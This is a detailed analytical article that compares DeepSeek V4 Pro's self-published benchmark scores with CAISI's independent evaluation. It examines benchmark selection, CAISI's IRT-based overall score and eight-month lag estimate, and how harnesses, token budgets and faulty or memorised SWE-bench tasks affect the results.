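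The missing scores matter most for claims of first place. V4 Pro had the highest score in three rows: LiveCodeBench, Codeforces and Apex Shortlist. Two scores are missing from the LiveCodeBench row and three from the Codeforces row, so Apex Shortlist is the only row where V4 Pro beat all five rivals, and it led Gemini there by only 1.1 points.

The Codeforces ratings also call for caution because DeepSeek built the test itself. It took 114 problems from 14 contests held between May and November 2025 and had each model write 32 solutions to every problem. For each problem, it repeatedly drew ten of the 32 solutions in random order, as if a contestant had submitted them one after another, and estimated the rating a person with those results would have earned. V4 Pro's 38-point lead over GPT-5.4 corresponds to winning about 55% of head-to-head contests, and DeepSeek called the two models comparable.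 The contests were at least five months old when V4 Pro came out, so published solutions could have been in the training data of any of the newer models.

It is often unclear who produced a rival's score. DeepSeek said it re-tested Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the million-token benchmarks so that all models had the same configuration. Its complaint about busy services shows that it also ran some tests on Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1. For most other scores, it didn't say whether it had run the test or copied a published result. Copying could explain some of the blank cells, since a rival's developer may never have published a result for that benchmark.

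The scores DeepSeek copied from its rivals are unlikely to understate them, because a company that tests its own model will usually look for settings that suit it. These scores may still be hard to compare with V4 Pro's, because DeepSeek ran its coding tests with its own harness. The scores DeepSeek produced for rivals could be too low if it used unsuitable settings, and the odd Opus 4.6 result on IMOAnswerBench is the one most worth checking. DeepSeek also ran Opus 4.6 itself on the million-token tests, but those results show no sign of this problem, since Opus 4.6 won both by more than nine points.

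### The losses DeepSeek published

DeepSeek's table includes results that a developer trying only to flatter its model would have left out. Among them are both million-token tests and the version of Humanity's Last Exam with tools, on which V4 Pro came last of six. Without those three rows, V4 Pro's record against Opus 4.6 would have been 8 wins and 10 losses instead of 8 and 13. DeepSeek also included Opus 4.6 in its in-house coding test, when it could have stopped at Opus 4.5, which beat V4 Pro by a single task.

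DeepSeek's table lists 67.9 for V4 Pro on Terminal Bench, the lower of two scores. GLM-5.1's developer had pointed out faults in the test environment, and V4 Pro scored about 72.0 on a corrected subset. DeepSeek kept the score from the original set for consistency. Rival models might also have scored higher on the corrected subset, but many readers would not have noticed the mismatch if DeepSeek had used the 72.0.

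DeepSeek also published its special mathematics prompt in full and released the weights, so other testers could try to reproduce its results. These disclosures make it unlikely that DeepSeek invented or grossly inflated individual scores, but they are much weaker evidence that the 22 benchmarks were representative.

### The choice of benchmarks

DeepSeek did not explain its choice of benchmarks. Six of the 22 rows are contest problems in mathematics or programming, one of the model's strongest areas. None of the 22 is a dedicated cybersecurity test or a set of abstract visual puzzles, both of which CAISI used. DeepSeek also reported no V4 Pro score on tau2-bench, which tests whether a model can handle customer-service requests while following a company's rules. A missing benchmark isn't proof that the model did badly on it, but it means DeepSeek's table has no measure of that skill.

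DeepSeek's own later figures show how much the choice matters. In August 2026 it released a finished version of V4 Pro, with a new model card that also gave scores for the April preview. NVIDIA's copy of the card, *deepseek ai deepseek v4 pro 0813*, describes the new set of ten benchmarks as covering coding, cybersecurity and tool use. The scores below come from Interfaze's copy, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, and compare the April preview with Anthropic's newer Opus 4.8.

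| Benchmark | V4 Pro preview | Opus 4.8 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 48.2 | 57.9 | 9.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 37.7 | 49.8 | 12.1 |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | 72.1 | 85.0 | 12.9 |
| Toolathlon-Verified | 55.9 | 76.2 | 20.3 |
| Cybergym (cybersecurity) | 52.7 | 78.3 | 25.6 |
| NL2Repo (work on whole code repositories) | 38.5 | 69.7 | 31.2 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 12.8 | 58.0 | 45.2 |

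Opus 4.8 is stronger than Opus 4.6, so these gaps can't replace the ones from April. But every row compares the same two models, and the gap still ranges from about 10 to 45 points. It is 20 points or less on the four tests that appeared in the April table in the same or an earlier version, and between 26 and 45 points on the three that did not.

In April DeepSeek was promoting the preview, but by August it was promoting the preview's replacement and had a reason to choose tests that showed a large improvement. The finished version scored 62.7 on DeepSWE, almost five times the preview's score. The August set of tests may therefore disadvantage the preview as much as the April set favored it.

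## What CAISI tested and found

V4 Pro did worse against US models on CAISI's tests than on DeepSeek's. It scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6 in mathematics and about the same in science, but well below it in cybersecurity, abstract reasoning and one of two software tests. CAISI combined the results into an overall score and based its eight-month estimate on that.

### The nine benchmarks

CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five domains: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek released the weights on 24 April, and CAISI dates its evaluation to April, so the testing took about a week at most.

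Three of the benchmarks are agentic. CTF-Archive-Diamond, the cybersecurity test, contains 285 difficult "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to exploit a flaw in a computer system to retrieve hidden text. CAISI drew them from a training platform built by Arizona State University. In SWE-Bench Verified, which DeepSeek also ran and listed as SWE Verified, the model has to fix real problems reported in 12 popular code repositories. In PortBench, which CAISI wrote, the model has to rewrite a working command-line tool in another programming language. CAISI scores the new version by the share of hidden tests it passes.

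In the other six, the model answers questions. GPQA-Diamond has multiple-choice questions that specialists get right and most non-specialists get wrong. FrontierScience, from OpenAI, has olympiad and research-style science problems, but CAISI wrote in its later report on GLM-5.2 that it had used only the olympiad part. ARC-AGI-2 has visual puzzles in which the model works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new case. The mathematics domain has three problem sets from contests for school students: OTIS-AIME-2025 (30 problems), PUMaC 2024 (55) and SMT 2025 (58).

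PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used are the two held-out benchmarks. The other seven are public.

CAISI wrote that it had committed to all nine benchmarks in advance and had not picked them by their results. Its September 2025 report on older DeepSeek models partly supports this. CAISI referred readers to that report for descriptions of five of the benchmarks, so it was using those five long before V4 Pro existed. The other four include the three on which V4 Pro did worst, and for those readers mostly have to trust CAISI. Even with a commitment in advance, a tester who knows where earlier Chinese models were weak can choose tests that expose the same weaknesses.

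### How CAISI ran the models

CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran them on rented cloud servers with Nvidia's H200 and B200 chips. It used the settings DeepSeek recommended, including the system prompt and maximum thinking. It reran GPQA-Diamond to check for configuration errors and got almost exactly DeepSeek's published score.

For the three agentic benchmarks, CAISI gave every model the same basic harness and the same budget of weighted tokens. It counts tokens the model writes at full weight, new tokens it reads at 23%, and all input tokens, including repeats, at another 2%. Repeats add up because an agent usually receives the whole conversation again at every step. If a model writes 100,000 tokens while fixing a bug, reads 200,000 new tokens, and receives 5 million input tokens in total, the weighted count is 100,000 + 46,000 + 100,000, or 246,000 tokens. That is about half of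 the 500,000 that CAISI allowed on SWE-Bench Verified.

In the May tests, CAISI probably ran GPT-5.5 with its system-level safeguards turned off, so that they would not block tasks such as writing attack code. CAISI described this setup in its GLM-5.2 report. The GPT-5.5 scores in that report match the May scores, allowing for rounding, on all eight benchmarks that appear in both, so they almost certainly come from the same runs. Turning the safeguards off is reasonable in a test of capability, but a customer who gave the public version the same cybersecurity tasks might see more refusals and a lower score.

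### The results

The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved or, for PortBench, the percentage of hidden tests it passed. The last row is CAISI's overall score, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Domain | Benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | CAISI's footnote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32 | 46 | 71 | V4 Pro's score is an estimate from a subset of tasks |
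| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 74 | 79 | 81 | CAISI's scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in system prompt, harness and token budget |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 44 | 60 | 78 | – |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74 | 72 | 79 | – |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90 | 91 | 96 | – |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 46 | 63 | 79 | Average score across tasks, which differs from the official scoring method |
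| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97 | 92 | 100 | – |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 | – |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96 | 94 | 99 | – |
| All five | Overall score | 800 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 1260 ± 28 | – |

On CAISI's tests, V4 Pro led Opus 4.6 on four benchmarks and trailed it on five, which is similar to its record in DeepSeek's table. Its largest lead was five points on OTIS-AIME-2025, which amounts to one or two problems out of 30. Its three largest deficits were 14 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, 16 on PortBench and 17 on ARC-AGI-2. On average, V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by almost five points, whereas in DeepSeek's table it led by about one.

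GPT-5.5 scored higher than V4 Pro on eight of the nine benchmarks and tied with it on PUMaC. CAISI's results table includes the smaller GPT-5.4 mini but not GPT-5.4, the other model that V4 Pro roughly matched on DeepSeek's data. Readers can therefore use the table to directly check the claim about Opus 4.6 but not the one about GPT-5.4.

V4 Pro's 32% cybersecurity score needs the most caution. CAISI ran the model on only some of the 285 challenges and estimated its score on the full set with the same statistical method it used for the overall score. The method can work well if the chosen challenges resemble the rest, because other models' results show how hard the untried ones are. But CAISI didn't publish the number of challenges V4 Pro attempted or a margin of error for the score, which it still listed as an estimate in July. The short testing period may explain why CAISI never ran the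 full set.

PortBench is the least precise of the other results. In July CAISI reported a score of 43.8% for V4 Pro, with a standard error of 5.4 points. That implies a 95% interval from about 33% to 54%, which is still below Opus 4.6's 60%.

One of CAISI's key findings was that V4 Pro scores better on DeepSeek's evaluations than on CAISI's. CAISI noted that its own set included non-public benchmarks, and that V4 Pro did worse on some reasoning and agentic tests missing from DeepSeek's technical report, citing the three tests with the large deficits as examples. It did not accuse DeepSeek of misreporting scores or training on test questions.

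A chart on the same page makes the contrast look starker than the full results do. One half shows benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, and the other shows benchmarks from CAISI's set on which, according to the caption, V4 Pro lags behind US models. This selection omits tests where V4 Pro matched or beat Opus 4.6, such as the mathematics sets. It doesn't affect the overall score, which uses all the domains.

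V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks CAISI compared, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. GPT-5.4 mini was the only US model left after CAISI excluded those that performed significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token.

### The overall score

CAISI used a method based on item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams, rather than a plain average of the nine percentages. A plain average would treat a point gained on an easy test like a point gained on a hard one. CAISI's method uses the record of which AI models solved which benchmark tasks to estimate the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulty together.

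CAISI used the simplest version, with one formula:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a particular model solves a particular task, θ (theta) is the model's capability, and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. If the model's capability equals the task's difficulty, θ − δ is zero and p is 50%. For a given task, p rises with the model's capability.

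Each model has one capability, θ, and each task has one difficulty, δ. Neither can be observed directly, so a computer searches for the values that best fit the actual results. CAISI weighted the five domains equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally, so the single abstract reasoning test counted as much as all the mathematics tests together.

CAISI reported capability on an Elo-style scale, where 200 more points mean about three times the odds of solving a task. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 75% chance means odds of 3 to 1. In a summary of its July report, CAISI (2026) described the scale as 400 points for ten times the odds, which is nearly the same.

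V4 Pro scored 800. On a task that it solves half the time, Opus 4.6, which scored 999, would succeed about 75% of the time, because a 199-point lead gives it odds of about 3 to 1. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points above V4 Pro, which gives it odds of about 14 to 1, or a 93% chance of solving the same task.

These differences are larger than most of those in the results table because a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. With the same 199-point lead, Opus 4.6 would solve about 14% of tasks that V4 Pro solves 5% of the time, and about 98% of those that V4 Pro solves 95% of the time. Both models pass most of the easy tasks and fail most of the very hard ones, so the average gap over a whole benchmark is smaller than the gap of 25 percentage points on tasks of medium difficulty.

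The formula's main weakness here is that it gives each model a single capability score for all kinds of task. It therefore predicts that Opus 4.6 will do better than V4 Pro on all nine benchmarks, but V4 Pro did better on four. CAISI chose this version for its simplicity and wrote that it predicts results well. That may be true across many models, but a single number poorly describes a model that is nearly level with the best in mathematics and far behind in cybersecurity.

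If the errors are independent, the gap in overall score between V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 is about five times the combined margin of error, which is too large to be chance. V4 Pro's lead over GPT-5.4 mini, which scored 749 ± 46, is slightly smaller than the combined margin, so the two could be equal. The margins are narrow enough that they probably don't account for the choice of benchmarks, and a different choice could change the scores by more than these margins.

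### From the score to eight months

In the last step, CAISI converted the score into a time lag. It matched V4 Pro to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, as Digital Today noted. That was about eight months before V4 Pro came out. The results table has no column for GPT-5, so readers have to rely on CAISI's text and charts for the match.

CAISI's trend chart plots models' overall scores against their release dates, with one line for the US frontier and another for the Chinese frontier. CAISI wrote that the US line tends to lead by roughly eight months, the same gap as for V4 Pro alone. The chart uses results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models. CAISI tested V4 Pro on only nine of the benchmarks and didn't name the other seven. In July, it listed six older benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam and MMLU-Pro, that it still used to place models on a later version of the chart. Most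 of the seven probably come from that list. Older benchmarks are useful because the method can compare two models tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models' results link those benchmarks.

The lines depend on fewer than 35 models because CAISI fitted them only to frontier models, which it later defined as those that scored higher than every earlier model from the same country. The July chart's lines also start with o1, the OpenAI model that CAISI uses to mark the start of reasoning at the frontier. A country may have only a few frontier models in such a short period, so one unusually strong or weak model can noticeably tilt its line.

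The chart is therefore weak evidence about whether the gap is growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, an early news report on the evaluation, presented the chart as showing a widening gap and added that CAISI probably had a political agenda. CAISI doesn't say in its text that the gap is widening. V4 Pro was also a large step forward for Chinese models. Digital Today put it about 200 points above Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which means about three times the odds of solving a given task.

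The margin of error on V4 Pro's score, 28 points in either direction, equals roughly half a month of progress at the US frontier. This estimate assumes that GPT-5 scored close to 800, in which case the frontier rose by about 460 points between August 2025 and GPT-5.5's release in April 2026, or 50 to 60 points a month.

The choice of tests and of the matching model can make a bigger difference. CAISI's July report found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, was about as capable as GPT-5.2 from December 2025. That is a lag of about six months. Yet GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro had very similar scores on the eight benchmarks for which CAISI listed both:

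| Benchmark | V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32 (estimate) | 39.3 |
| PortBench | 43.8 | 41.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 73.6 | 75.3 |
| FrontierScience | 73.5 | 74.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 90.4 | 91.4 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97.1 | 98.6 |
| PUMaC 2024 | 96.4 | 95.5 |
| SMT 2025 | 95.7 | 97.8 |

The only difference of more than about two points is in cybersecurity, where V4 Pro's score is an estimate. Even so, CAISI matched GLM-5.2 to a US model four months newer than GPT-5. This may be partly because CAISI had changed its tests in the meantime. For the July score, which used 15 benchmarks, it dropped ARC-AGI-2, where V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by the most, and added ExploitBench, a new cybersecurity test for which V4 Pro has no score. CAISI's July tables don't include overall scores, so it is hard to separate the effect of the new tests from a real difference between the models.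 "About eight months" is a fair reading of the May data, but a somewhat different set of tests could plausibly have given six.

### The 2 May update and the promised papers

CAISI updated the evaluation page on 2 May, the day after publishing it, but did not say what it had changed. The change could be anything from a corrected typo to a revised score. The V4 Pro scores in the July report match those now on the page, so CAISI has not revised them since.

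On the same page, CAISI promised to publish a fuller account of its scoring method "in the near future" and a detailed description of PortBench at an unspecified date. It appears to have published neither by early December 2026. A list of the centre's news from early June, on NIST's website, included neither, though it did include an earlier NIST publication, AI 800-3, which recommends that evaluators use an explicit statistical model when they analyse test results. IRT is such a model, but AI 800-3 gives general advice and doesn't explain how CAISI applied IRT to V4 Pro.

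Politics may have played a part in the delay, but there is no direct evidence of this. In June, the Wall Street Journal cited unnamed sources in reporting that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Ted Budd (2026), a US senator, then wrote to two senior White House officials asking them to let CAISI publish where possible. He cited the V4 Pro evaluation as an example of its work comparing Chinese models with American ones. CAISI released its GLM-5.2 report on 17 July, so any pause was either short or incomplete.

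An appendix of about a page in that report has the fullest description of the method so far. It repeats the formula and also defines a frontier model, gives the starting point of the trend lines and states that CAISI calculates a separate score for cybersecurity. Elsewhere the report explains how CAISI scores PortBench and counts weighted tokens.

CAISI hasn't said how it scores PortBench results in its formula, which deals with tasks that a model either solves or fails. PortBench gives partial credit, so a rewritten program that passes 70% of its hidden tests could count as a failure, a success or seven-tenths of a success. The choice could affect V4 Pro's overall score, because PortBench is one of the tests on which the model trailed most. CAISI also hasn't published the number of programs in PortBench or the languages involved.

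The centre's later publications, under its new name, cover other subjects. The centre worked with Scale AI, which makes data and tests for AI developers, on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. CAISSI's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft that the centre opened for public comment on 24 November, is about measuring uplift, the extra help a person gets from an AI system.

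## Two tests that both sides ran

DeepSeek and CAISI both ran V4 Pro on two benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified. The model and the tasks were the same, so any difference in scores must come from how each side ran the test, or from chance. Their scores agreed on the science questions in GPQA Diamond but differed on the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified.

| Benchmark | Tester | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6's lead |
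|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | DeepSeek | 90.1 | 91.3 | 1.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | CAISI | 90.4 | 91 | about 0.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek | 80.6 | 80.8 | 0.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | CAISI | 73.6 | 79 | about 5.4 |

On the software repair test, CAISI's score for V4 Pro was seven points lower than the one DeepSeek reported, and its score for Opus 4.6 was about two points lower. The comparison is more direct for V4 Pro, because DeepSeek may have copied its 80.8 for Opus 4.6 from Anthropic, which would have used a different test harness.

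### What the GPQA match rules out

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so each is worth about half a point, and V4 Pro's two scores differ by less than one question's worth. CAISI took the match as evidence that it had set the model up correctly.

This is a good check for some faults. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4 Pro scored only 72.9 on GPQA Diamond in DeepSeek's own tests with thinking turned off. If CAISI had run the model without thinking, or with damaged weights or badly formatted prompts, its score would almost certainly have been much lower than 90.

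The match doesn't confirm that V4 Pro was reasoning at full effort, because the model scored 89.1 in High mode, only a point below Max. But using High mode by mistake would explain little of the software result, since DeepSeek's High score on SWE-bench Verified was 79.4, 1.2 points below its Max score.

The GPQA match also doesn't test the parts of the setup specific to agentic work. A GPQA question takes one reply, whereas a software repair can take dozens of steps. A tester's software could misread the model's commands or drop its earlier reasoning between steps without affecting the GPQA result. CAISI wrote that it followed DeepSeek's recommended setting for preserving reasoning, which makes lost reasoning less likely. It hasn't published an equivalent check on an agentic benchmark. CAISI added a second check for GLM-5.2, but that was a mathematics test.

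CAISI's score of 73.6 on SWE-bench Verified matches the one DeepSeek reported for V4 Pro with thinking turned off. This is more likely a coincidence than a sign that the model's reasoning somehow didn't help in CAISI's agent, since many other differences between the set-ups could also lower the score by seven points.

### Whether the gap could be chance

A model's score depends partly on which tasks happen to be in the benchmark. The usual measure of this is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a score:

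standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. For a score of 80% on 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 points. The 95% margin of error is about twice that, so each SWE-bench Verified score has a margin of almost 4 points either way.

The gap between two scores has a larger margin of error than either score alone, because both are uncertain. If the runs are independent, the standard errors combine as √(1.8² + 2.0²) = 2.7 points, which gives a margin of about 5.3. Opus 4.6's lead of about 5.4 points is almost equal to that margin, so chance might explain it.

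CAISI's figures make the lead less certain. In July it gave V4 Pro's score a standard error of 2.8 points, compared with 2.0 for GLM-5.2, which had a similar score. By the formula for standard error, 2.8 points fits a run of about 250 tasks, but CAISI's version of the benchmark has 489. CAISI probably ran V4 Pro on only about half of them, as it did with some of the cybersecurity challenges, although it didn't say so for this benchmark. With the larger standard error, the margin on the gap rises to about 6.6 points, and the lead is no longer statistically significant. If the tasks it ran were harder than average, they would also have lowered V4 Pro's score but not Opus 4.6's.

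The difference between V4 Pro's own two scores is better established. The seven-point fall is slightly more than twice its standard error of 3.3 points, so chance alone would produce a fall that large about one time in 30.

These calculations are too cautious in one respect, because they don't account for both models having faced many of the same tasks. Most easy tasks are easy for both models and most impossible ones are impossible for both, so those tasks don't help show which model is better. A more precise method compares the models task by task and counts only the tasks on which their results differ.

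Suppose both models attempted all 489 tasks, and Opus 4.6 solved 386 while V4 Pro solved 360. If Opus 4.6 alone solved 49 tasks and V4 Pro alone solved 23, they had the same result on the other 417. The lead is still 26 tasks, or 5.3 points, but the margin of error falls to about 3.4 points, so the lead is clearly larger than chance would explain. CAISI must have the task-by-task results because its scoring method uses them, but neither it nor DeepSeek has published them.

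A model's score changes from one run to the next, even on identical tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks, using three models and two harnesses. Scores from single runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A power analysis in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found that detecting a real two-point improvement takes about nine runs, and a one-point improvement about 36. V4 Pro's seven-point fall is outside the range of 2.2 to 6.0 points, although *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions against treating that range as universal.

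### Steps, context and weighted tokens

CAISI ran the repair tasks with the ReAct agent built into Inspect. In ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", the model reasons about what to do, runs a command and reads the result, repeating these steps until it submits a repair or runs out of budget.

DeepSeek's harness was almost as simple. It gave V4 Pro a command line and a file editor, and allowed up to 500 steps and a context of 512,000 tokens. The two harnesses may therefore differ more in their limits than in their tools.

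DeepSeek limited the length of the conversation at any one moment to 512,000 tokens, while CAISI limited the weighted total over the whole task to 500,000. In a long task, repeated input uses up most of CAISI's limit.

For example, suppose a conversation grows evenly towards DeepSeek's full limit, by about 1,000 tokens a step, with half written by the model and half returned by the computer. After 190 steps, the weighted count is:

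- about 97,000 for the text the model has written, at full weight
- about 22,000 for the new text it has read, at 23%
- about 370,000 for the 18.5 million tokens of input it has received in total, at 2%

That makes about 489,000. CAISI would end the run within a few more steps, while DeepSeek would allow another 300.

However, few repairs take that long. The evaluation company Vals AI ran both models, and its *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists an average of 2.00 million tokens per task for "DeepSeek V4", almost certainly the April version of V4 Pro, and 1.20 million for Opus 4.6. Most of DeepSeek's tokens must be repeated input, because its average task cost only $0.44, which would buy at most about 126,000 output tokens at DeepSeek's list price. By CAISI's weights, the average V4 Pro task would then count as at most about 165,000 tokens, a third of the budget.

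Some tasks will have used far more tokens than the average. A study of eight models on SWE-bench Verified, summarised by OpenTrain AI, found that total tokens can differ by a factor of up to 30 between runs of the same task. In a small trial of the cheaper V4 Flash, Hugging Face's *DeepSeek V4 Flash SWE-bench Verified Trajectories* (2026) recorded between 125,000 and 1.34 million tokens per task.

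The token budget could explain V4 Pro's entire drop if it cut off 7% of the tasks and the model would otherwise have solved all of them. That is unlikely, because many of the runs the budget stopped would probably have failed anyway. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open-weight models on a harder set of repairs, and they typically wrote 1.6 to 2.0 times as much in failed runs as in successful ones. CAISI could settle the question by publishing how many V4 Pro runs hit the limit.

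The research group Epoch AI allows more, capping each task at 2 million tokens of new reading and writing plus 20 million tokens of repeated input. By CAISI's weights, this is roughly two to five times CAISI's budget. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that models hit these limits only when something had gone wrong, such as getting stuck in a loop. Scores rose significantly when Epoch AI introduced the limits in February 2026, but it upgraded its harness and test environments at the same time, so the effect of the budget alone is unknown.

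The UK's AI Security Institute tested the effect of the token budget alone on other benchmarks. Its *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the total budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on Terminal Bench 2.0 and SWE Pro, and that a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. Most SWE-bench Verified tasks are repairs that would take a person less than an hour, so the effect there should be smaller.

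CAISI also left out 11 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, but this hardly matters. Even if V4 Pro had solved all 11 in DeepSeek's run, removing them would lower its score only from 80.6 to 80.2.

### How much a harness can change a score

Changing the harness can easily move a score on this benchmark by seven points. Vals AI tested GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified with three harnesses. The model scored 82.6% with mini-SWE-agent (which offers only a command line), 76.4% with OpenAI's Codex and 76.2% with Factory. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites independent monitoring that found differences of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

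An older model shows a similar range. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of published results, lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 52.8% with mini-SWE-agent, 63.2% with a fuller set of tools and 63.7% in Anthropic's own harness. According to the survey, settings such as retries and reasoning effort weren't always the same, so the harness may not account for the whole difference.

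If DeepSeek designed its harness to suit V4 Pro, that could explain why V4 Pro's score fell more than Opus 4.6's in CAISI's harness. The evidence that models do better in their makers' harnesses is mixed. In *SWE-Test* (2026), a benchmark for finding software vulnerabilities, Kimi K2.6 scored 16.7% in Moonshot's harness and 3.7% in a neutral one. Qwen3.7-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 13.3% in its maker's harness and 0% in the neutral one. But *SWE-Serve* (2026) found the reverse for two US models on 53 engineering tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 both scored 75.5% with mini-SWE-agent, but 73.6% and 69.8% respectively in their makers' harnesses.

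Sometimes the harness mainly affects how many tokens a model uses. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another. With a fixed token budget, a difference like this can lead to different scores.

The closest evidence for DeepSeek's models comes from *When Agents Fail* (2026), which ran V4 Flash four times on 45 SWE-bench tasks in several harnesses. V4 Flash's average success rate was highest in Codex, at 36.1%, compared with 32.2% in OpenCode. With so few tasks, that four-point difference could be due to chance.

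V4 Pro's drop in score is therefore ordinary for a change of harness, and it doesn't mean that either tester made a mistake. DeepSeek tested what V4 Pro can do with tools and limits that DeepSeek chose, and CAISI tested what it can do in a plain agent on a fixed budget, so neither score is the "true" one.

### The same test in a third set-up

Vals AI ran both models in the same harness, mini-SWE-agent, and set the token limit as high as possible. V4 Pro scored 77.4% and Opus 4.6 scored 78.2%. V4 Pro's score is about midway between DeepSeek's and CAISI's, but the 0.8-point gap between the two models is much closer to the gap DeepSeek reported. The benchmark's maintainers also use mini-SWE-agent to compare models, and SWE-bench describes it as a simple ReAct loop. So using a simple agent is not enough by itself to put V4 Pro five points behind Opus 4.6.

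On the 42 longer tasks, which would take a person one to four hours, V4 Pro solved 45% and Opus 4.6 solved 43%.

CAISI and Vals AI have six recent models in common on this benchmark:

| Model | CAISI | Vals AI | Difference | Tokens per task (Vals AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro | 73.6 | 77.4 | −3.8 | 2.00 million |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3 | 82.8 | −7.5 | 1.54 million |
| Opus 4.6 | 79 | 78.2 | about +1 | 1.20 million |
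| Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 88.6 | −1.5 | 1.61 million |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | 82.6 | −1.6 | 0.98 million |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73 | 73.0 | about 0 | 1.76 million |

The two Chinese models scored noticeably lower in CAISI's tests, while the four US models scored about the same. Token use doesn't explain this well, because GPT-5.4 mini used more tokens than GLM-5.2 and its score didn't drop. Another possible reason is that CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers but reached the US models through cloud services. A fault that affected only long, multi-step work on CAISI's servers would lower the Chinese models' scores without affecting their GPQA Diamond results. There is no direct evidence of such a fault, and V4 Pro's 3.8-point difference is within the margin of error.

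An earlier comparison doesn't fit the pattern. In CAISI's December 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking, GPT-5 scored 63.0% and Kimi scored 56.2%. Vals AI reports 69.0% and 60.2%, so CAISI's score was 6.0 points lower for the US model and 4.0 points lower for the Chinese one.

In its eight-month estimate, CAISI matched V4 Pro to GPT-5 overall. On SWE-bench Verified, though, V4 Pro is more than ten points ahead of GPT-5 in CAISI's results and more than eight ahead in Vals AI's. CAISI's own comparison is less reliable because CAISI may have changed its set-up between the two reports. Even so, V4 Pro's lower score on this benchmark does not explain why CAISI rated it level with GPT-5.

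### Faulty tasks and remembered answers

SWE-bench Verified had become a poor test of strong models before V4 Pro came out. OpenAI, which had helped create it, examined 138 tasks that its o3 model couldn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that 59.4% of them had serious faults. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that the task didn't. For example, one repair failed unless the model named a new function `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't include.

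That comes to about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI had estimated an error rate of 5 to 10%. If OpenAI is right and those tasks are close to impossible, an honest solver could expect to score no more than about 84%. DeepSeek's scores for V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 are both just below this, so the benchmark had little room to show a difference between them.

Later models scored well above that level. By September 2026, Vals AI had measured Opus 5 at 97.0% and DeepSeek's finished August version of V4 Pro at 96.4%. Some of the faulty tasks may have been solvable, or the models may have guessed or memorized what the hidden tests required. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models.

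OpenAI found evidence that models had memorized parts of the tasks. It used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about them, and each could reproduce some of the original fixes or exact details from the task descriptions. OpenAI didn't test any DeepSeek model, so its study gives no reason to think V4 Pro was more or less contaminated than its rivals.

Contamination can't easily explain the seven-point difference between DeepSeek's and CAISI's scores. V4 Pro had the same training in both tests, so any answers it had memorized could have inflated both scores alike.

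A harness can also let a model look up the answer. A code repository's history may include the fix that a human later wrote, so Epoch AI removes that history and blocks internet access. DeepSeek's description of its coding harness and CAISI's two 2026 reports don't mention either precaution. If only DeepSeek or only CAISI took these precautions, that would be another reason for their scores to differ.

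OpenAI first recommended SWE Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE Pro's tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. In DeepSeek's table, V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by two points on SWE Pro, and that gap therefore needs as much caution as the near tie on SWE-bench Verified.

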